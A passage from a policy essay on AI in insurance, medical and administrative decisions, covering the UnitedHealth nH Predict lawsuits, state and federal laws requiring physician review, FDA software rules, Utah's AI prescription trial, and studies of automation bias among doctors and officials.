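Carol Clemens is one of the plaintiffs. By her account, which Ziegler retells, she entered a nursing facility in December 2023 after a life-threatening collapse. She could not eat solid food or walk without help, and her doctor had prescribed a stay until at least 18 January. After ten days the insurer decided to stop paying. It rejected her appeal within a day, and she went home on 3 January. Three days later she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed.

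The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the program override doctors and knew that the program had a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure does not measure the error rate across all refusals.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the claims. He allowed the breach of contract claim because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and it wanted the court to settle that point for the named patients before anything else. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota noted in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that it had already refused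 this request. It ordered the company to produce documents on how the program works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and what incentives staff had when they recommended care. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suspicious, but the program arrived with a new contractor's staff and methods, and the Senate figure cannot show which of them caused it. Staff incentives may be better evidence. If the company disciplined staff for departing from the predicted length of stay, a doctor's formal power to disagree would mean little, as it did for the Polish employment officers who were afraid to correct an algorithm's profile.

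In September, Potter (2026) wrote *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* to correct social media posts that presented the case as breaking news. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Neither the Minnesota court nor the California one has yet decided whether a doctor really made the disputed decisions.

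Both suits depend heavily on the insurers' promise that doctors would decide. An insurer could remove that promise from next year's documents, and then only legislation would require a doctor to decide.

### The Medicare rule and the state laws

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a federal rule, 42 CFR 422.566(d), already requires the decision to be first "reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" with relevant expertise. The rule does not specify what the reviewer must read. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a further rule, effective since January 2024, that lets plans use AI but requires medical-necessity decisions to be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual". Senate investigators complained that the agency that runs Medicare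 had given too little guidance on how to keep predictions separate from decisions. In April 2025 the agency chose not to adopt further AI safeguards it had proposed.

States have filled in some of the detail, and their laws differ in what they ask of the doctor.

The mildest laws require only that a human make or approve the final decision. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Washington's SB 5395, in force since June 2026, lets only licensed professionals refuse requests on medical grounds and forbids insurers to rely solely on AI. Georgia's new law requires a licensed provider to review and approve each refusal. RISE, an organisation that serves health plans, reports in *AI health insurance laws* (2026) that Iowa lets AI do the first review of a request but not serve as the only basis for refusing it.

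Other laws require the reviewer to check the patient's records. Since July 2026, Indiana's HB 1271 has barred insurers from downcoding a claim, or paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, solely on the basis of AI unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record.

Under a rule in California's Health and Safety Code that predates concerns about AI, "No individual, other than a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" competent in the clinical issues may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Taken literally, "no individual" restricts only people, so software could refuse requests. Drozd avoided that result by asking who had really made the decision. Since January 2025, SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has closed this gap by naming software directly. It also requires the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering"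 the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances.

Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise "independent medical judgment", and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Utah's SB 319, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the professional to reach an independent medical judgment not dictated by AI recommendations.

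Alabama's SB 63, in force since October 2026, mainly regulates the information used in the decision. An insurer that uses AI must base its decisions on the patient's own history and circumstances as the treating provider presents them, and must certify each year that its AI does not rely on group data. A model that processes the whole file might meet that standard better than a hurried doctor.

Two summaries of Texas's 2025 statute, SB 815, differ on what it prohibits. The Kansas researchers describe it as a ban on using AI to make adverse decisions, with AI allowed only for administrative support and fraud detection. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, describes it as a ban on refusals without human oversight. Under the first description, using an LLM to draft the medical reasons for a refusal may be illegal even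 if a doctor signs it, while under the second, the doctor's involvement could be enough to comply.

### A doctor, a digest and a draft letter

Suppose the woman with the 300-page file asks her health insurer to pay for three more weeks of rehabilitation. An LLM condenses the file to one page and drafts a letter refusing the request because she missed assessments, so there is not enough evidence that she is improving. The insurer's doctor spends four minutes reading both carefully, finds them convincing and signs the letter. Both documents leave out the neurologist's letter on page 212, which explains why she missed the assessments.

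This is probably lawful in Washington, Georgia and Iowa, because a licensed doctor considered the request, had the power to approve it and decided to refuse. Drozd's reasoning about 1.2 seconds does not obviously extend to four minutes of attentive review. A lawyer could argue that the doctor relied solely on AI, since every fact the doctor saw came from the model, but the insurer would answer that the medical judgment was the doctor's own.

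A law that requires review of the medical record should produce a different result, because a one-page digest is not the record. If Indiana's rule applied to this kind of refusal, the insurer would lose. The insurer has a slightly better argument under California's wording because it can say that the doctor "considered" the woman's clinical history through the digest, but it is hard to see how the doctor reviewed that history.

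Independent judgment is the hardest standard to apply because nobody can inspect a doctor's reasoning. A doctor who reads the model's reasons before forming a view may sincerely agree with them, and neither the doctor nor a court could easily say what the doctor would have thought without them. If the insurer removed the draft letter and kept the digest, the doctor's judgment would be more independent but would still rest on the facts the model had selected.

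Reading the record and judging independently are separate protections. A doctor who opens all 300 pages and then signs whatever the software recommends meets Indiana's requirement, and one who sees only the digest but often overrules the software arguably meets Utah's. The woman could wrongly lose her rehabilitation under either law. Arizona's law comes closest to requiring both protections, and its reference to "any other source" is broad enough to include the digest.

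| Law | What it requires | Is a digest and a draft letter enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Review by a professional with relevant expertise | Unclear |
| Washington, Georgia, Iowa | A human makes or approves the refusal | Probably |
| Alabama | Decision based on the patient's own history | Depends on what the model processed and used |
| Indiana (downcoding) | Review of the medical record | No |
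| California | Clinician reviews and considers the clinical history | Doubtful |
| Utah, from January 2027 | Independent judgment that AI does not dictate | Doubtful |
| Arizona | Individual review and independent judgment | Probably not |

Insurers fairly complain that under the stricter laws, a doctor must read 300 pages for every refusal, and premiums have to cover the high cost. But insurers can save doctors' time elsewhere, since they don't need a doctor to approve a request. According to Cooley, insurers refuse roughly a quarter of requests. If software correctly approves 7,500 of 10,000 requests, then at ten minutes a request, the doctors' work falls from about 1,670 hours to about 420. They could then spend forty minutes on each remaining request without working more hours than before.

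Insurers already use AI more for approvals than for refusals. In a survey by state insurance commissioners, 68 per cent of companies selling individual medical insurance reported using or exploring AI to approve requests, and 12 per cent to refuse them. The 12 per cent figure may be too low, because a company can truthfully report that a doctor refuses requests even if its software picks them out and the doctor refuses them in seconds. British employers' accounts of "decision support" are unreliable for the same reason.

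Automatic approval also gives the doctor a hint. If the software approves every request it can, the doctor knows that it did not approve the ones that remain. An insurer could weaken the hint by also sending the doctor some requests that the software would have approved, but this would require some extra reviews.

Ziegler doubts that more rules about how insurers reach decisions will help much. She would rather make Medicare Advantage insurers disclose more about their refusals and make it easier for patients to appeal. Cigna's forecast that 5 per cent would appeal supports her point about appeals, because an insurer loses little from a wrong refusal if almost nobody objects. Washington already requires insurers to report how many requests they refused with the aid of AI, and Maryland requires quarterly reports on refusals that record whether software played a part. These figures would be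 more informative if the states also recorded how long doctors spent on reviews, which Cigna was already tracking.

### Federal limits on the state laws

Many patients get no benefit from the state laws. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs health plans that employers provide and overrides most state laws that relate to them. It does not override state laws that regulate insurance, so those laws can apply to an employer's plan if the employer buys a policy from an insurer. They generally cannot apply if the employer pays claims from its own funds and hires a company like Cigna only to process them, and most Americans with employer coverage are in plans of this type. Illinois's new law on downcoding explicitly exempts such plans.

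ERISA also limits what a patient can win in court. A patient who sues successfully can usually recover the refused benefit, but not compensation for the harm the refusal caused. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva on this problem, describes patients facing AI refusals under ERISA as being in a "Kafka-esque situation".

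The federal government has also tried to restrict state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI but dropped it from the final bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to identify and challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order cannot override state statutes, though the threat of a lawsuit may still discourage states from passing or enforcing them. In May, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, still described federal AI legislation as a prospect.

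A federal ban on state AI regulation might not apply to state laws that cover software, a clerk and an outside consultant equally, such as Arizona's prohibition on relying solely on "any other source" and California's older rule on who may refuse care. ERISA would still apply to them. A statute that singles out AI is more vulnerable to such a ban.

Meanwhile, Medicare itself has started using AI to review requests for advance approval. Its WISeR trial began in six states in January 2026 and covers certain services in traditional Medicare, which had previously required little advance approval. Companies use AI to screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Federal officials say advance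 approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

The companies in the trial earn a share of the spending they avert, so they profit from refusals. The Georgia justice of the peace had a similar financial interest because he earned a fee only when he issued a warrant. None of the state laws on independent judgment applies to the companies. Their clinicians may judge every case honestly, but the companies' financial interest makes a clinician's signature a weaker safeguard.

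### "Independently review the basis": the device-law test

Under US federal law, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, and its maker may then have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must work from medical information and not analyse images or signals, so a program that reads mammograms cannot qualify, even if a radiologist can easily check its results. The software must also let the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the clinician to "rely primarily" on them.

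Under the exemption, a doctor's check in effect replaces the FDA's. That is reasonable for a program that calculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, because a doctor can look up the formula and repeat the calculation. If doctors do not or cannot check a program's output, patients have neither safeguard.

Under the FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, the maker should describe in plain language, in the software or its labelling, the program's logic, the data behind it and the studies that tested it. The software or labelling should also show the clinician which facts about the patient the program used, and warn of missing or unusual data. The FDA thinks a clinician in an emergency has no time for an independent review, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify. The revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of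 a list of options. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the rest of the test.

An LLM fits this test badly. Suppose one reads a patient's records and recommends a blood thinner, citing an irregular heartbeat, the patient's age and a published guideline. The doctor can confirm all three in a couple of minutes. But if the records also mention a bleeding ulcer four years ago and the model leaves it out, the doctor can verify everything on the screen and still prescribe a drug that is dangerous for this patient. To be sure nothing is missing, the doctor has to read the records, or at least know the patient well.

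Whether an LLM qualifies depends on what "basis" means. If it means the reasons that would justify the recommendation, an LLM can give reasons that a doctor can check against the records and the guideline. If it means the process that actually produced the recommendation, no LLM currently qualifies, because nobody can trace that process. The FDA's request for a description of the program's logic suggests the second meaning. The statute's purpose arguably supports the first, since doctors have always relied on textbooks and colleagues without knowing how they arrived at their advice. Unlike a textbook, though, an LLM reads the patient's records and chooses which parts to mention.

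Makers can also meet much of the test on paper, because it depends on their intent. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the agency's position depended on how strongly lenders actually relied on its scores. An American company can state that doctors should not rely primarily on its software, cite a source for each recommendation, and still sell the product to clinics where doctors have six minutes per patient. Trials of doctors using LLMs are better evidence than the label of whether doctors check the output. The FDA could ask makers for that kind of evidence, but this would require much of the work that the exemption was meant to spare them.

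### Prescriptions without a signature

A system that treats patients with no clinician involved cannot use this exemption, because there is no professional to do the review. Utah has begun to test such a system. Silverboard and colleagues describe a trial there that allows AI to renew certain routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It operates in a regulatory "sandbox", a programme in which the state relaxes particular rules for a company and watches the results.

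The state announced the trial in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. A patient answers the system's questions, and the system checks the existing prescription and decides whether to renew it. The trial started with about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could act alone in that class. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

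Doctronic told the state that its AI had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, and a different one in the other four. That is encouraging, but urgent care is a different task from renewal. A patient with a sore throat has a new problem to describe, whereas the danger in a renewal is often a change that the patient has not noticed. Someone who takes metformin for diabetes may feel well while their kidneys deteriorate until the drug is no longer safe, and only a blood test will show it. The system can refuse to renew without a recent result, and such a rule probably matters more than how well the model converses.

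Reviewing 250 renewals would catch a common error but not a rare one. If doctors found nothing wrong in any of them, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (the usual upper limit is three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, harmful errors would affect 1,200 patients over 100,000 renewals. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, doctors would have to review about 3,000 renewals in a class without finding an error. Utah could reach that number by having doctors check a random sample after the system starts working alone, which would not delay anyone's medicine.

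A fair assessment also has to compare the system with current practice. Many doctors renew routine prescriptions in seconds, sometimes from a list that an assistant has prepared, and patients who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets for high blood pressure. If the AI asks about side effects every time and the doctor's office never does, the patient may be safer without a doctor's signature. Utah will learn whether this is true only if it also counts missed doses and hospital visits among similar patients who renew in the ordinary way. It can't learn this from how often the AI agrees with doctors, because the doctors' renewals also need testing.

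Delaware, by contrast, now forbids any "nonhuman entity" from holding a licence as a doctor or nurse, and Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The FDA would therefore have to assess the system before it treated anyone, which the Utah trial does not require.

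## Do people who review with AI still judge for themselves?

Laws that require a doctor's independent judgment, or meaningful human involvement, depend on reviewers usually noticing and rejecting wrong recommendations. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the recommendations and counting how many of the errors reviewers accept. In 2025 and 2026, several teams did this with doctors advised by an LLM.

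### How to measure independent judgment

Reviewers can agree with software blindly or after careful reading, so researchers separately measure how often reviewers correct the software when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 90 are wrong, and three officials each review all of them.

| Official | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overridden | Agreement with the software |
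|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 of 90 | 0 of 910 | 100% |
| Overrides one in ten at random | 9 of 90 | 91 of 910 | 90% |
| Reads the files | 54 of 90 | 18 of 910 | 93% |

The official who overrides the software at random ends up with 172 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as the software would have made alone. The official who reads the files ends up with 54, although the two officials' rates of agreement with the software differ by only three percentage points.

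An official who approves everything unread is rubber-stamping, even if the software never makes a mistake. Relying on software is justified when the reviewer has good reason to expect it to be right, as when an accountant trusts a spreadsheet to add up a column. Automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, is harder to detect than rubber-stamping because a reviewer who misses an error might have missed it without the software too. To show that the software caused the mistake, a researcher has to know what reviewers decide without it.

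A reviewer can change their mind without being biased. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their classification of a mammogram, or their confidence in it, after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, which is a good reason. Others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment, and this was the main reason when they changed only their confidence.

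In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered sixteen multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an LLM's answer and the medical texts it cited, rated whether each text supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors who had been wrong when the LLM was right switched to the right answer 64.3 per cent of the time, and doctors who had been right when the LLM was wrong kept the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time.

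These doctors still used their own judgment, since they sometimes kept an answer that the LLM contradicted. But when the LLM contradicted a correct answer, they gave it up about a third of the time. Overall, the LLM's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

Doctors were more likely to follow the LLM, whether it was right or wrong, when they thought its citations supported it. Those who thought that at least one cited text supported the LLM's answer adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they saw no support. When the LLM was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a text seemed to support the LLM, and in 23 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations deliberately, so convincing citations may have been more common on harder questions. Still, the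 US exemption for medical software whose basis a doctor can review relies on doctors making this kind of check.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions compared with having no AI, because they also include the benefit of correct suggestions.

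*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed twenty hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The doctors given the errors scored 73.3 per cent on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their top choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

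The gap of nearly 12 points is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. The gap arose even though only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group without AI, though, so it can't show how these doctors would have done alone. It also can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had it. Even after twenty hours of training, the doctors fell well short of catching every error, and few officials or insurers' doctors are likely to get that much.

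A reviewer can also judge the evidence correctly and still act on the software's opinion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates from an LLM. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the treatment plan to follow the LLM. An agency that checked only whether its staff had read the file properly would miss this.

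### When people override good advice

Too little deference also causes errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, and half of the doctors could also use an LLM. The doctors with the LLM scored a median of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so those who had it must have passed over much of its correct advice.

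Later results are better. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM as a first opinion and as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI medical opinions, reports that doctors diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Written cases favour the LLM because everything relevant is already in the text, whereas a doctor who has met the patient may know something that nobody wrote down.

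As software improves, a careful reviewer can start to introduce more errors than they correct. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Suppose an official overrode software at those rates, and 50 of its 1,000 recommendations were wrong. The official would correct 22 of the wrong ones and overturn 95 of the right ones, leaving 123 wrong decisions instead of 50. The official would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than about 19 per cent of the recommendations were wrong.

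That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but often they aren't. If an insurer's doctor can only turn refusals into approvals, overriding a correct refusal costs the insurer some money, while upholding a wrong one deprives a patient of treatment. A law could reasonably allow many needless approvals in order to reduce wrongful refusals.

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people override AI for good reasons. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained software to predict how well each person did. A "generic" version of the AI used gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" version did not.

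The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

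Participants followed the two versions equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The generic AI still influenced the outcome. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A regulator that took frequent overrides as proof of meaningful involvement would have passed these reviewers,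 even though their overrides didn't remove the software's bias.

The professionals in the experiment saw only six characteristics of each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score. In interviews afterwards, participants said they could contribute most by assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

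### Reading a summary instead of the file

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on how AI affects people, cites a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people read either a text or an AI's summary of it. Good readers understood less from the summary, and the researchers suggest that summaries often omit details that matter for full understanding. Officials and judges are presumably good readers, so they may lose the most understanding when they read a summary instead of the full text.

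People also tend not to go back to the original. According to *First Impressions* (2026), people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links below it. The paper also describes a study in which AI summaries of online arguments made one-sided threads look balanced. An official deciding a claim has more reason to check than someone searching for a restaurant, so these results suggest a tendency but don't show how strong it is in an office.

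Some doctors already sign AI-written records every day. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Forty-four per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the notes. Forty-one per cent corrected nearly all their notes, and 16 per cent corrected a tenth or fewer. A doctor who was at the consultation can check the note against memory, but an official reading a summary of someone else's interview cannot.

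In 2024, the UK Home Office piloted an LLM tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers decide whether to grant asylum partly on the basis of these interviews. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the pilot's two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without it in each phase. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

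Caseworkers with the tool took 23 minutes (32 per cent) less time to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. The department found no effect on the quality of decisions. Its quality checkers reviewed a sample from each group and upheld a similar proportion of decisions, though the evaluation does not give the sample size.

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore provides a useful estimate of how often the tool fails, but no evidence of whether caseworkers notice. Without the specialists, caseworkers would receive about 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000 cases. If they noticed half, the decisions for the other 45 people would start from an inaccurate or incomplete account of their interview. Keeping the specialists would prevent some of this, but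 checking a summary for omissions requires reading the transcript, which would use up much of the time the tool saves.

Some of the other findings are based on very few people. Only 26 caseworkers answered the first survey, and the department discarded the second because it had six responses. The evaluation reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the first survey. None of the eleven caseworkers the department interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence because people seldom notice automation bias in themselves.

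The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said the missing references were why they saved little time. A caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary has to search up to 50 pages to check it, and so has a strong reason to leave it unchecked.

The Home Office defends the tool by pointing to its limited role. In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). The software gives no verdict, but an omission from its summary can still determine the outcome of a claim. In another answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the Home Office gives the 9 per cent figure and says it has not yet put the tool into operational use. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent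 investigation by the office of the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration and for remedies for affected applicants.

Prison officials in Catalonia have long used a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reporting that officials disagree with the program 3.2 per cent of the time, and an official evaluation that found only 18 per cent of prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. That doesn't make the other 82 per cent of ratings wrong, since "high risk" may only mean riskier than average. But the software does not display the 18 per cent figure, and an official who didn't know it could not judge how much weight to give the rating.

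### Better results with less human review

The best evidence that less human review can be safe comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the image and helped them spot cancers. The interim findings included a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which also covers the full results.

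Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. The main outcome was the number of cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did so.

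The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but the number missed and discovered later fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have shown up within two years if screening had not found them. Finding some of them early probably helped, but others might never have caused harm.

In the screening trial, patients did at least as well with far less of radiologists' time, which is evidence against requiring two human readers. But the trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not test whether the radiologists judged independently. If the AI was good enough, a radiologist who marked whatever it marked could have contributed to the same result. To test for independent judgment, the researchers would have needed to record each radiologist's reading before showing them the AI's, or to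 include images they knew the AI had misread.

The Swedish result is consistent with experiments in which radiologists follow bad advice. If an AI is wrong about 2 per cent of images and radiologists follow it in a third of those, its bad advice causes errors in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and its correct advice can easily prevent more errors than that.

The case for extending this to welfare or asylum is weaker. Researchers can count missed tumours because they usually grow and a doctor finds them, but a person wrongly refused asylum may leave the country without anyone learning that the decision was wrong. Each mammogram in the trial also had at least one human reader, so the trial supports replacing the second of two radiologists but offers no direct evidence about an official who reads none of the file.

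### Deciding before seeing the output

Many proposals to restore judgment have reviewers reach their own view before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people who would otherwise accept a suggestion without much thought. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment behind *To Trust or to Think* (2021) in which people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better than those who saw it first, but they still followed it too often.

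Agudo and colleagues found that the benefit of judging before seeing an AI's assessment can disappear once people see it. They asked 150 adults in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements in three cases, with an AI assessment that was wrong in the last. In that case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the assessment. When those who had judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2 per cent were right. The other group scored 34.2 per cent at the same step, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

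Judging first also has a drawback when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI's assessment was correct, 63.2 per cent of those who saw its assessment first got both right, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who judged without it.

Radiologists behaved similarly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had altered 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before making their own reading, and in 33.9 per cent when they saw it afterwards.

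Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative AI, concludes that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent, and three cognitive forcing measures failed. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made the bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures frustrating. Staff with a daily quota will probably look for ways to avoid them.

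Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the software's recommendation may still be worthwhile, because it leaves a record. If an official writes down "grant" and changes it to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation, a supervisor or a court can ask why. The warrant software that reports defects only after a judge has recorded a provisional decision would have the same advantage. The experiments let people drop their first answer without giving a reason, so they don't show whether requiring a reason would help.

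### Making errors easier to see

In the Milan study, heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both error rates, to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent. The study had only six readers, and all of them did the heatmap readings last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The cited texts in the dermatology study seem to have had the opposite effect on wrong answers. This is probably because a radiologist can look at the marked area and see that nothing is there, while a doctor reading a passage about the right disease has to work out whether it supports the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations, which give less of the answer, also reduced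 reliance on wrong suggestions in puzzles and proofreading.

Page references would make it easy to check what a summary of a long file contains, but they would not reveal that something was left out, like the neurologist's letter in the disability claim.

Another remedy uses more AI to warn the reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

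Outcomes did improve, but the doctors may only have moved their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. Cases where ChatGPT is wrong and the light is green would test their own judgment, and these will occur whenever the other models make the same mistake.

### Planted errors and minimum times

The Dutch data protection authority recommends planting errors, but there is better evidence that this tests whether reviewers catch mistakes than that it makes them more careful. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55 per cent of the largest planted errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest, so an agency that plants only obvious mistakes will overrate its staff. It also needs to plant a fair number of errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent, so the results are more reliable for a whole office than for one person. It's plausible that staff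 who expect planted errors would read more carefully, but these experiments can't confirm it because they concealed the errors or used them only to score reviewers.

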